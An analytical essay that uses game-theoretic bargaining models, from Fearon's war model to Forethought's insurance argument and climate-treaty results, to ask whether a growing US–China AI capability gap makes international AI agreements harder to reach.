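# Whether AI agreements become harder to reach as power gaps between states grow

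## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An international AI agreement is a deal in which states accept limits or common rules on how they develop and use advanced artificial intelligence. Governments might want one because they fear what a rival could do with the technology, or that nobody will be able to control it. The states negotiating it would be unequal. In late 2026 the United States leads in AI and China is second, about seven months behind by the estimate Finke uses in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

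The *capability gap* is how far the leading state's AI is ahead of another's, measured in test scores, computing power or months. Researchers and officials disagree about how a wider gap would affect the chances of a deal. The *frontrunner* is the state that is ahead and looks set to stay there. A *trailing state* is behind but still able to compete, or at least to obstruct.

### Two claims about a growing gap

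On one view, states can reach a deal over superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, because none of them knows who will build it first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a deal in which the United States and China could each promise, before either has built it, to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. Both could want this, because a guaranteed 20 percent of future power is worth more to a state than a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one of them has built superintelligence, it has no reason to share. Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of what people can. Its paper *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares such a deal to insurance, which a homeowner can buy only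 before lightning strikes. States that do not know which of them the terms will favour negotiate behind a *veil of uncertainty*.

The argument requires a state to prefer the guaranteed 20 percent to the gamble. A risk-averse state does, because it values the first few percent of power more than the last few. A state that valued every percent equally would be indifferent between the two, and one that wanted supremacy above all else would gamble.

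The rival claim is that dominance makes agreement possible, on the leader's terms. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, wrote in *2028* (2026) that the prospects for engaging China on AI safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", and that democracies need a lead to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, speaking during the Beijing summit of May 2026, gave the American lead as the reason Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails at all. Anthropic also argues that companies hurry releases and governments hesitate to regulate when rivals are closely matched, so a comfortable lead leaves room for caution. Anthropic and Bessent both want an American lead for other reasons as well, so their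 statements are weak evidence about what moves Beijing.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, draws a different conclusion from the same American strength. It argues that the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and could regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. If that is right, a lead may make the trailing state more willing to sign an agreement and the leading state less willing. Chatham House also identifies an obstacle that has little to do with the power gap: China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

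The two claims conflict less directly than they first appear to. Forethought is asking when both states would agree to be bound. Anthropic and Bessent are talking about when China would negotiate and accept terms that Washington likes, which could happen even if Washington agreed to very little itself.

### What states might agree to

How much a power gap matters depends largely on what the agreement covers. The most modest agreements set up crisis channels, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in 1963. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the hotline agreement came only nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that nuclear talks had produced nothing of substance before it. American and Chinese officials discussed a slightly more ambitious agreement in Beijing, a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state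 actors. Neither kind of agreement requires the leading state to give up any of its lead.

Monitoring is more demanding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes AI chips with a tamper-resistant component that would let their owner prove to other governments what the chips are being used for. In a stricter version, the component would also block forbidden uses. Both versions require a registry of chips, random inspections of data centres and some oversight of chip factories. Intelligence agencies would presumably still look for hidden facilities.

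Other proposals limit development itself. Finke considers a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI system. This would slow progress without stopping it, since better data and algorithms would still improve AI systems, and the signatories could raise the ceiling in steps as safety improves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses a stricter proposal, a full pause, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, freeze development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. The most restrictive proposals are open-ended. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China lead a coalition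 that halts all progress towards superintelligence, and they alone form its initial governing council.

Under Forethought's power-sharing deal, the parties agree in advance how to divide what AI eventually makes available, at a time when either might otherwise take nearly all of it. Such a deal need not slow anyone down.

A growing power gap may not affect all of these agreements equally. A frontrunner can install a hotline without weakening its position, but a training ceiling limits what it does best. If it promises to share future gains, the surer it is of winning them, the more it expects to give up.

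### What "asymmetry" refers to

People who say that the two powers are asymmetric may mean the size of the gap today, where the gap is heading, how much a lead is worth, or how sure anyone is about the other three. Any one of these can easily change without the others changing.

Even today's gap can be measured in more than one way. Gan, an economist, separates the distance in capability from the *calendar lag* (how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now) and from *catch-up time* (how long the leader could halt and still be ahead). In his illustrative scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up if the leader halted, because it advances mostly by absorbing the leader's methods and has less left to absorb as it gets closer. These numbers are assumptions, not estimates of either country, but the distinction matters to a negotiator because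 catch-up time is how long a state has to react if the other side cheats.

It also matters whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightens its controls on chip exports and stops Chinese companies from copying its models, and that China could draw level or even overtake if it does not. A seven-month lag means something different to a trailing state that expects to close it than to one that expects it to triple. Expectations also matter when the capability gap stays the same. In Gan's scenario, both countries freeze their AI but their stocks of chips keep growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarted could catch up. The time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years in.

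The value of being ahead also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The winner's advantage ranges from 0, where coming second brings no disadvantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Near the top of that scale is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A wide gap in a technology that spreads quickly may matter less than a narrow gap in one that confers such dominance. The model also includes the harm from losing control of the AI, which both states would suffer and which can outweigh any gain from winning.

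Their last variable is uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and how much capability it would take. In the model, when states are confident about this, the frontrunner becomes self-assured and the trailing state desperate, and both are inclined to race. Moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational. The effect is similar to that of the uncertainty in the insurance argument, but the two are distinct, because two governments could know exactly who is ahead and still not know whether being ahead will decide anything.

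### The vocabulary of bargaining

A state compares any proposed deal with its *outside option*, which is what it expects to get without an agreement. For AI, that is usually a race that the state could win or lose and that could end in disaster. The *bargaining range* is the set of terms that every party prefers to its outside option. The *surplus* is the parties' total gain from an agreement, relative to their outside options.

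In an example from Forethought, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser would get 1. Each state values resources by order of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is therefore worth only as much to each state as a guaranteed 100 units, which is its outside option. Any division that gives both states more than 100 units is within the bargaining range, including an equal split of 5,000 each.

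Political scientists developed this way of thinking to explain war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides would prefer to a risky and costly fight, even when one side is stronger. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies international conflict, concluded that the likely winner has more bargaining power and should get a better deal, but both sides still have reason to settle. If AI races work the same way, a power gap moves the bargaining range towards the frontrunner but doesn't by itself explain why states fail to reach a deal.

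When the proposed terms are worth less to one party than its outside option, the other can add a *side payment*, a benefit of a different kind such as money, chips or market access. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a model of when this is necessary. It sets the value of an equal agreement at 1. The value of racing is the prize for winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the chance of coming first. With a prize of 1.5 and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a state should join if its chance of winning is below about 74 percent. A frontrunner with an 80 percent chance would get 1.08 from racing and would stay out. The trailing state could persuade it to join with concessions worth a little over 0.08. Evidence that the risk of catastrophe was nearer 20 percent could also persuade it. The model treats losing the race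 as no better than catastrophe, which probably makes racing look less attractive than governments would find it.

No court or police force can make the great powers keep an agreement, so it has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that at every stage each party must do better by complying than by cheating. Whether it does depends on how soon the others would notice a violation and what they could still do about it. A deal can be attractive to everyone when they sign it, but a year later one of them may do better by cheating.

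### What "harder to reach" can mean

The claim that a power gap makes agreement harder can mean four different things. The surplus may shrink, leaving less to gain and less to pay inspectors with. The bargaining range may narrow, so that fewer terms are acceptable to both sides. Enforcement may weaken. Or the only terms left may seem unjust to one side.

In Forethought's example, whether agreement becomes "harder" as the power gap grows depends on which of these problems one means. If the American chance of a decisive advantage rises from 50 to 90 percent, the surplus shrinks considerably, but both sides would still take an equal split over the race, so a Chinese government that insisted on equal treatment could still have it. At 95 percent it could not, because the United States accepts an equal split only up to a chance of roughly 92 percent. Even then, there is still some unequal division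 that both prefer to racing.

Enforcement can become easier as the power gap grows. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But the follower gains less from an agreement if the leader would come out of a race with the larger share of control. When Gan raises the leader's share from 50 to 55 percent, cooperation can hold only until about month 11 of the pause, down from about month 19. A growing advantage could therefore make cheating easier to deter while giving the weaker party less reason to comply. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the advantage lies in computing power or in the share of control expected from a race.

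Injustice is the hardest of the four to model because it concerns terms that a state refuses even though they are better than its outside option. CFR expects the Chinese government to view any agreement that limits China's AI as a form of arms control, which it regards with scepticism. Such scepticism differs somewhat from a sense of injustice, but either can prevent a deal that is well inside the bargaining range, and a larger side payment may not help.

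## How a gap changes the terms each side will accept

Suppose two states want the same territory, and either can go to war for all of it. Fearon sets the value of the whole territory at 1. State A would win the war with probability *p*. Fighting would cause losses of *c* to A and *d* to B, on the same scale. A expects *p* − *c* from a war and won't settle for less. B expects 1 − *p* − *d*, so it will let A have anything up to *p* + *d*. The bargaining range runs from *p* − *c* to *p* + *d*, so its width is *c* + *d*, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

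In Fearon's example, two players, A and B, can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. At even odds, the fight is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives A between $30 and $70. If A's chance of winning rises to three in four, the fight is worth $55 to A and $5 to B, and the range moves to between $55 and $95. It is still $40 wide, but it no longer includes an equal split, because A would rather fight than take $50.

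The range of deals both sides would accept changes width only when one side is very likely to win. With a 90 percent chance of winning, A would demand at least $70. B would expect to lose money by fighting, so it would accept a share of $0. A's share cannot exceed $100, so the range is $30 wide.

Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what the states stand to gain, so the same losses count for less when winning matters more to them. Money spent on an AI race might look trivial beside a decisive strategic advantage, but a catastrophe that destroyed what the states were competing for would not, because the more they valued it, the more they would lose.

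### Power and existing benefits

States may fail to reach a deal even when there is a range of terms both would accept. Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether equality or dominance makes peace more likely. Some favor dominance because a much weaker state would be foolish to fight, while others favor equality because it restrains everyone's demands. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, points out that these effects work against each other. As a state gets weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, but its rival also demands more.

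In Powell's model, two states take turns proposing how to divide territory, and either can attack instead of answering. Neither knows how costly the other would find a war. A state can credibly threaten to fight only if it expects to gain more from fighting than it already has, so the danger comes from a mismatch between power and benefits. The probability of war is zero when each state's share of the territory equals its chance of winning, even if the shares are far from equal. In the case Powell works out in full, a state that holds half the territory but has an 80 percent chance of winning faces a 21 percent chance of war. The probability of war levels off at 25 percent once the chance of winning and the share of territory differ by 50 percentage points.

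The mismatch causes war only because of the uncertainty. If each state knew the other's costs, the satisfied one would concede just enough to prevent an attack.

Powell returned to bargaining under the threat of force in *In the shadow of power* (1999). *A Theory of Power Wars* also identifies a mismatch between military and political power as the main cause of war. The result depends on how the states bargain. Powell notes that in an earlier model of Fearon's, where one state seizes something and dares the other to reverse it, the risk of war doesn't vary with the balance of power. Statistical studies of past wars also conflict, and Powell thinks this may be partly because they did not account for how the states had divided the benefits beforehand.

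If the same logic holds for AI, an agreement that treats the states as equals would suit an even race but fit poorly if one state were very likely to win. A junior role would also be a poor fit for a state that had nearly caught up. Powell's model holds the balance of power fixed, so it leaves out the further problems that arise when the balance shifts after the states have signed.

### The same model applied to an AI race

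In a simple example, the two states are in an AI race instead of a war, and the prize is worth 1. The race ends in a catastrophe with probability *r*, which leaves both states with nothing. If there is no catastrophe, the frontrunner wins the prize with probability *p*, and otherwise the trailing state wins it. An agreement avoids the catastrophe. Neither state is averse to risk. The frontrunner expects (1 − *r*)*p* from racing, and the trailing state expects (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*).

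Fifteen percent is a reasonable starting value for *r*. Roussel and colleagues use it for a race to superintelligence, citing surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers put the chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control at 10 percent or more. They acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain. The other numbers here are illustrative.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Frontrunner's share under a deal | Width of range | Extra the frontrunner needs on top of an equal split |
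|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.425 to 0.575 | 0.15 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.595 to 0.745 | 0.15 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.765 to 0.915 | 0.15 | 0.265 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.855 to 0.905 | 0.05 | 0.355 |

As long as the risk stays at 15 percent, the range stays 0.15 wide. An equal split drops out of it once the frontrunner's chance of winning passes about 59 percent, which is not a very large lead. A growing gap therefore rules out equal terms long before it rules out all terms. The surplus is also 0.15 throughout, because the agreement's only benefit is to avoid the catastrophe. (In Forethought's example it shrank as the odds tilted, because the states there were averse to risk.)

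A side payment could make an equal split acceptable to the frontrunner. If the frontrunner has a 90 percent chance of winning the race, it would need something worth at least 0.265 in addition to its half of the prize. The trailing state would be willing to provide this, since half the prize is worth 0.5 to it and the race only 0.085, but it might struggle to find the means. A state that is behind in AI would probably have to offer money or trade concessions, and it would have to offer more as the gap widened.

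Equal limits on AI development can still leave countries with unequal shares of control. In the pause that Gan models, each country keeps the share of control it would have expected from a race. Its gain from the pause is the fall in catastrophe risk multiplied by everything it stands to lose, plus the development costs it saves. With survival worth 1 and full control worth another 4, each country gains 1.5 when they expect equal shares of control. If the shares are 60 and 40 percent instead, his formula gives the frontrunner a gain of 1.62 and the trailing state 1.38, which add up to the same total. A mutual pause therefore favours the frontrunner without any side payment, which makes it easier for the frontrunner to accept and may make it harder for the trailing state.

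### When a lead changes the risk

The bottom row of the table shows what happens if a comfortable lead makes the race itself safer, for instance because the frontrunner has time to work on safety. If the risk falls from 15 to 5 percent, the bargaining range shrinks to a third of its width, because the lead has already removed some of the risk that a treaty would remove. Inspections that reduce the two states' combined payoff by 0.06 would have left some of the surplus from a treaty before, but would now use up more than all of it.

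In a more extreme case from Gan's simulations, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent when both countries race at full speed. It falls to 29 percent if the frontrunner alone pauses for 12 months and to 27 percent if both do, so the other country's cooperation lowers the risk by only two percentage points. Cooperation matters much more in a longer pause. A frontrunner that paused alone for more than 12 months would lose its lead, but a mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone when the first country completes its development. If the trailing country's programme stays dangerous until it too is complete, the risk with a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent.

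A lead could also raise the risk, if the trailing state cut corners to catch up. The surplus would then grow with the gap.

Governments' beliefs about the risk matter as much as the risk itself, and the frontrunner's beliefs matter more as its lead grows. In the example, if the two states disagree about *r*, the width of the range is the average of their estimates, weighted by each state's chance of winning. Suppose the frontrunner has a 90 percent chance of winning and sees no risk at all, while the trailing state puts the risk at 15 percent. The range is then 0.015 wide. If they swap beliefs, it is 0.135 wide. Persuading the trailing state that AI is dangerous therefore does little to widen the range if the frontrunner remains unconvinced.

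McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, take a position close to that of a frontrunner that sees little risk. They argue that the United States is the clear leader, that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and that binding limits would let other countries catch up. They support dialogue on safety but think it would be foolish for the United States to "tie its own hands". Their conclusion depends on the risk being low as well as on the American lead. If *r* is zero, the range shrinks to a single point, and even two evenly matched states would gain nothing from a deal. They also expect illiberal states to cheat, an objection that would hold even if the risk were high.

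A government could instead regard catastrophe as far worse than losing the race, as the model by Roussel and colleagues allows. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the range of splits that both sides accept at even odds triples to 0.45, and the frontrunner accepts an equal split until its chance of winning reaches about 76 percent.

### Prizes that are hard to divide

So far the states have been able to divide the prize in any proportion, but control of the first superintelligence might not be divisible. If only one state can have it, the frontrunner's share is either 0 or 1, and neither is within any range in the table.

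Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because states can usually add money or link the dispute to another issue. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. In the AI example, one state would keep control and pay the other. At even odds, that payment would have to be worth at least 0.425. If the frontrunner is 90 percent likely to win, 0.085 would be enough, so a wide gap reduces the payment needed if the prize is indivisible. This is the model's strongest support for the view that dominance helps, although the frontrunner ends up with control and the trailing state gets only compensation.

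A lottery would also work in theory. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts between families. A draw that gave the frontrunner an 84 percent chance of control would be worth more to both states than the race, but it is hard to imagine a government proposing one to its public. Fearon notes that before the Franco-Prussian War, probably nobody thought of having the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns, and the idea would have been unworkable domestically. He suspects that domestic politics is usually the real obstacle when an issue looks indivisible. A lottery for superintelligence would also require the loser to honour the result.

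### When both sides expect to win

Fearon's range can disappear if the two sides disagree about *p*. If both players in the $100 game are certain of victory, each demands $80 and no split satisfies both. In the AI example, a deal is possible only if the two states' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than about 118 percent. A frontrunner that gives itself an 80 percent chance could not reach a deal with a trailing state that gives itself 40 percent. If the risk of catastrophe were 5 percent, the limit would be about 105 percent, because the states would gain less by avoiding a safer race.

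A large and visible lead should reduce this kind of disagreement, since the trailing state would find it harder to believe that it was winning. But *p* is the chance of eventually winning, and test scores only show who is ahead now. A government may also know things about its own programme that its rival doesn't. Fearon regards such private information as the only fully rational reason for two states' estimates to differ. He accepts that analysts can also read the same evidence differently when a subject is complicated, which seems at least as likely with AI.

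### States that care about relative position

In all these examples, a state cares only about how much it gets. The political scientist Joseph Grieco objected in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states also care about how much their rivals get. With no higher authority to protect them, they may refuse a beneficial deal because the other side would gain more. Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) quotes Grieco's formula, in which a state values a deal at its own payoff minus *k* times the amount by which the other state's payoff exceeds its own, where *k* measures how much the state minds being behind.

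Lieshout found that the formula leaves more room for cooperation than Grieco's argument does. By Grieco's reasoning, a state that gets 25 from a deal while its partner gets 60 should refuse, but with *k* at 0.7 its utility is slightly positive, at 0.5. Lieshout's larger objection is that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state will join an alliance that benefits its ally more if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

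If both states in the AI example follow Grieco's formula and compare the deal with the race, the width of the range becomes *r* divided by (1 + 2*k*). With *k* at 1, the range shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05 at every size of gap, so concern for relative position makes agreement harder. The range shrinks because a catastrophe leaves both states with nothing, and so neither behind the other, which makes it less frightening to a government that cares more about its relative position.

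Snidal (1991) concluded in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that states' concern about gaining less than their rivals impedes cooperation between two states, but matters much less when there are more than two competitors. An AI race between only the United States and China is therefore close to the worst case for cooperation.

Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), traced states' concern with relative gains, represented here by *k*, to the constraints they face, whereas others had assumed it was a preference. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post that draws on his work, argues that how much a state cares about relative gains depends on how secure it is, and so needs to be explained. Lieshout thinks differences in capability reduce this concern. That is plausible for a frontrunner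 so far ahead that its rival's gains cannot threaten it. But if a lead of a few months could be decisive, even a small concession might look dangerous, and *k* could be high on both sides.

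## Why not knowing who will lead can help

Uncertainty about who will win prevents agreement when it lets both sides expect to win, but it can help when both accept that they don't know. The idea that uncertainty can help began in moral philosophy and reached the study of treaties through economics.

### From fair institutions to treaties

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing how to organise society without knowing which position in it they would occupy. According to Forethought's summary of his result, people who maximise their expected utility would all choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The philosopher John Rawls put people behind a similar *veil of ignorance* in 1971, but thought they would be more cautious and choose whatever was best for the worst-off.

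Nobody actually stands behind such a veil. The economist James Buchanan relied instead on people's real uncertainty about their future circumstances, which Liberty Fund (2013) contrasts with Rawls's device. In 1985 he and Geoffrey Brennan named this uncertainty the "veil of uncertainty". They were thinking of rules that cover many cases and last a long time. A dairy farmer who would fight a cut in milk subsidies might accept a general ban on political interference in prices, because he can't easily tell whether he would gain or lose from it overall.

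The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international regimes, the rules and institutions through which states manage shared problems. *The politics of international regime formation* (Young, 1989) describes how states bargain over these institutions. *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young, 1991) traces the veil to anything that makes it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect one's interests over time. By this reasoning, the duration of an AI agreement matters. A training ceiling that expired in six months would obviously hold back the frontrunner more than anyone else, but it is much harder to say whom a rule would favour over thirty years.

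In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a related bargain in which AI companies would promise to share any profits above some enormous threshold with all of humanity. At signing, the promise would cost a company very little, because the company would be unlikely ever to reach the threshold. Researchers at Oxford developed a version called the Windfall Clause in 2020. But two states that each have an even chance of dominating the world would give up far more than such a company, so they need a better reason to sign.

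### Forethought's model

In Forethought's example, the reason is insurance. Each state's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so the winner's 10,000 units are worth 4 and the loser's single unit is worth 0. If the United States wins with probability *p*, the race is worth 4*p* to it and 4(1 − *p*) to China. Converted back into resources, their outside options are 10^(4p) units for the United States and 10^(4(1−p)) for China. The surplus is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after each state has received its minimum:

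Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

| American chance of winning | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 9,353 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

A moderate American advantage reduces the surplus only slightly. When the United States has a 70 percent chance of leading, about 95 percent of the original surplus remains, and most of the loss comes after that chance passes 90 percent. The United States stops accepting an equal split at about 92 percent, because the 5,000 units it would receive have a utility of only 3.7. For the same reason, China would refuse an equal split if the American chance were below about 8 percent.

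Even at 99 percent there is room for a deal. The United States would win 9,900 units on average, but because it dislikes risk it would settle for 9,120. China would win about 101 on average and would settle for just over 1. A guaranteed 9,899 for one and 101 for the other would therefore suit both better than racing. The same reasoning works at any odds short of certainty, although the weaker state's share becomes tiny. (Strictly, the formula stops working at about 99.999 percent, because it leaves the loser's single unit out of the total to be divided.)

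### Why the leader may hold out

Forethought also argues that the surplus can be expected to shrink over time. Suppose the American chance is 80 percent, and within a year both governments will learn something that moves it to 70 or 90 percent, with equal probability. The surplus is now 8,409 units. It would grow by 944 at 70 percent and fall by 2,392 at 90 percent, an average loss of 724. The two governments cannot expect the news to favour one side, because today's estimate would already include any change they both expected. Some average loss is therefore unavoidable whatever the starting odds, since each further step away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than the one before.

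The frontrunner, the United States, still has a reason to wait. Suppose that whenever the two states sign, each gets its minimum plus half the surplus. If they sign today, the United States gets 5,789 units and China gets 4,211. If they sign in a year, the United States gets either 5,308 or 6,989. Even though it dislikes risk, it values that prospect as much as 6,091 guaranteed units, about 300 more than it would get today. Waiting would leave China worse off by the equivalent of about 450 units. China could therefore offer the United States 400 extra units to sign today, and both would be better off than if they waited.

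Forethought describes this concession as coming out of the surplus that delay would destroy. That somewhat overstates the loss from delay, because a deal signed next year would still divide all 10,000 units. In this example, waiting is as bad for the two states as losing about 150 units, because they don't know what terms they will get. The loss would be much larger if one state might win before they signed.

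### How much depends on the assumptions

Logarithmic utility makes these states extremely cautious, since at even odds each would settle for about 1 percent of everything. If they valued every unit equally, their minimums would add up to 10,001, leaving no surplus at any odds. Square-root utility, which Forethought uses in a simpler example, assumes less caution than logarithmic utility but more than valuing every unit equally. With the same prizes, it gives a surplus of 4,900 at even odds and 1,763 at 90 percent, and the United States would accept an equal split only if its chance of winning were no more than about 70 percent. A government that reasoned as Rawls recommends would consider only the worst outcome and accept anything above 1 unit, however likely it was to win.

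It isn't obvious which of these best describes a government. A small share of the wealth that superintelligence might create could make any country rich, which suggests that the first few percent of it matter most. But a state that wants to be ahead for security or status gets little satisfaction from coming second, even if it is well off.

The two states in the model also agree about the odds, but the result doesn't depend much on this. If each gave itself a 90 percent chance of winning, each would demand at least 3,981 units, and the two demands would still fit easily within 10,000. The states can still reach an agreement when their estimates add up to 180 percent, compared with 118 percent in the earlier catastrophe example, because each is so afraid of losing. Different expectations about the future are more of a problem, because a trailing state that privately expects to catch up within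 a year would rather wait and negotiate then.

The assumption that the loser keeps almost nothing matters a good deal, because states with less to lose have less reason to insure themselves. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone a reliable first strike or a perfect defence against nuclear weapons. Even a state with huge economic and military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If the loser kept 1,000 units and the winner got 9,000, the surplus at even odds would be 4,000. The frontrunner would reject an equal split once its chance of winning passed about 73 percent.

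### Insurance and the avoidance of catastrophe

In Forethought's example, the surplus from a deal almost disappears as the odds tilt toward one state, whereas the bargaining range in the catastrophe example stayed the same width. The race in Forethought's example destroys nothing, so a deal's only benefit is to remove the uncertainty about who wins, and a state that is nearly certain to win faces little uncertainty. The states in the catastrophe example were risk-neutral, so they placed no value on removing that uncertainty, and the danger they wanted to avoid was the same whoever was ahead.

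Governments could have both reasons to sign. Suppose the race in Forethought's example also carried a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that left each state with 1 unit, and that an agreement would remove this risk. A frontrunner certain to win if there was no catastrophe would value the race at only 2,512 guaranteed units, so it would accept an equal split. It would also accept at any other risk above about 7.5 percent. A government that disliked risk this much and took the danger seriously would have reason to sign even if it knew who was ahead.

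### What models of climate treaties show

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades: whether countries should negotiate a climate treaty before or after they learn how much each will gain from it. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, considered three countries that pay the same costs to reduce pollution but will turn out to benefit by different amounts. All three join if they negotiate before they know who will benefit most, but at most two join if they negotiate afterwards. Na and Shin concluded that better scientific information could leave the world worse off.

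A two-country example with payoffs from *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) shows why not knowing can help. Cutting pollution costs each country half the square of its own cut. For every unit that either country cuts, one of them gains 1 and the other gains 2. Without a treaty, they cut 1 and 2 units respectively. The treaty that maximises their joint gain requires each to cut 3 units. If both know which country is which, the one that benefits less stays out, because its net gain is 1.5 with the treaty and 2.5 without it. If neither knows, each expects a net gain of 4.5 with the treaty and about 3.4 without it, so both sign.

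A side payment would work as well as not knowing who will lead. One country gains 3.5 from the treaty, so it can easily compensate the other for its loss of 1.

Finus and Pintassilgo extended the model to any number of countries and found that the value of the veil depends on what it hides. Without side payments, and with at least four countries in all, three join a treaty if they don't know who will benefit, but only two join if they do. If countries are instead unsure how much everyone will benefit, three join whether or not they find out, but finding out makes them better off because they can match their efforts to the size of the problem. With side payments and ten or more countries, the total payoff is higher if countries learn who will benefit before they negotiate, because countries with different stakes have more to gain from cooperating and can share the gains. *The role of uncertainty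 and learning* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2013) describes the conditions under which the veil helps as "rather the exception than the rule".

Not every model fits this pattern. Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph found in 2008 that learning generally reduces welfare even when the level of damage countries learn about is the same for all of them. Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph added risk aversion to that model in *International Environmental Agreements with Uncertainty, Learning and Risk Aversion* (2014), and found that learning can help countries that are only slightly averse to risk but harms more averse ones. This agrees with Forethought's example, where the veil is valuable because the states are so cautious. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, also extended Na and Shin's model to more countries but found that the timing of negotiations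 made no significant difference. Dellink and Finus, in *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (2012), reached much more favourable conclusions about learning using a richer climate model that allowed for regional differences and side payments.

The model in Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014), *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*, may be a closer parallel to AI. In it, countries' own pollution affects the chance of a sudden increase in damage, much as a faster race might raise the chance of an AI catastrophe. This kind of uncertainty can bring more countries into a treaty, and full cooperation is possible in the model only with such uncertainty.

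For AI, the most useful of these results is probably the distinction between who gains and how much everyone gains. Evidence that AI is dangerous to everyone could make a deal easier to reach, while evidence about which state will win could make it harder. Kolstad and Ulph's result is a reason to be cautious about the first of these claims. The climate models also depend largely on free-riding, since a country that stays out of a treaty still benefits from the others' cuts. A state that stayed out of an AI agreement would also be tempted to overtake the states that joined.

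### When uncertainty leads to miscalculation

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks uncertainty is the main danger. When a state can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive or offensive, it assumes the worst and arms itself, and the rival does the same. Kreps blames this uncertainty for the repeated crises between Washington and Moscow from 1945 to 1962, over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects the problem to be worse with AI, because governments can count missiles but much of the progress in AI is hidden in private code and data. She concludes that the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and that faster, more visible progress towards AGI could make the world safer. AGI might also help governments predict how a rival would react in a crisis.

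The argument assumes that governments can see one another's test results and the scale of their training runs, and that AGI is otherwise 15 to 30 years away. In his chapter, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage disputes the benefits of speed, arguing that fierce competition makes companies take less care over safety. The three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if others do. By 2025, companies that once held back a new model for months had reduced external testing to a few days or a few weeks. Brundage also expects AI to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the period that worries Kreps will be short anyway, and hurrying through it would gain little. The collection's editors add that competition might make governments and companies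 less open.

Kreps worries that states will misjudge a rival's current capabilities and intentions, whereas Forethought's deal depends on states not knowing who will eventually win. Two governments could know each other's present capabilities exactly and still not know who will win, so greater openness would not necessarily remove that uncertainty, although it would surely reduce it.

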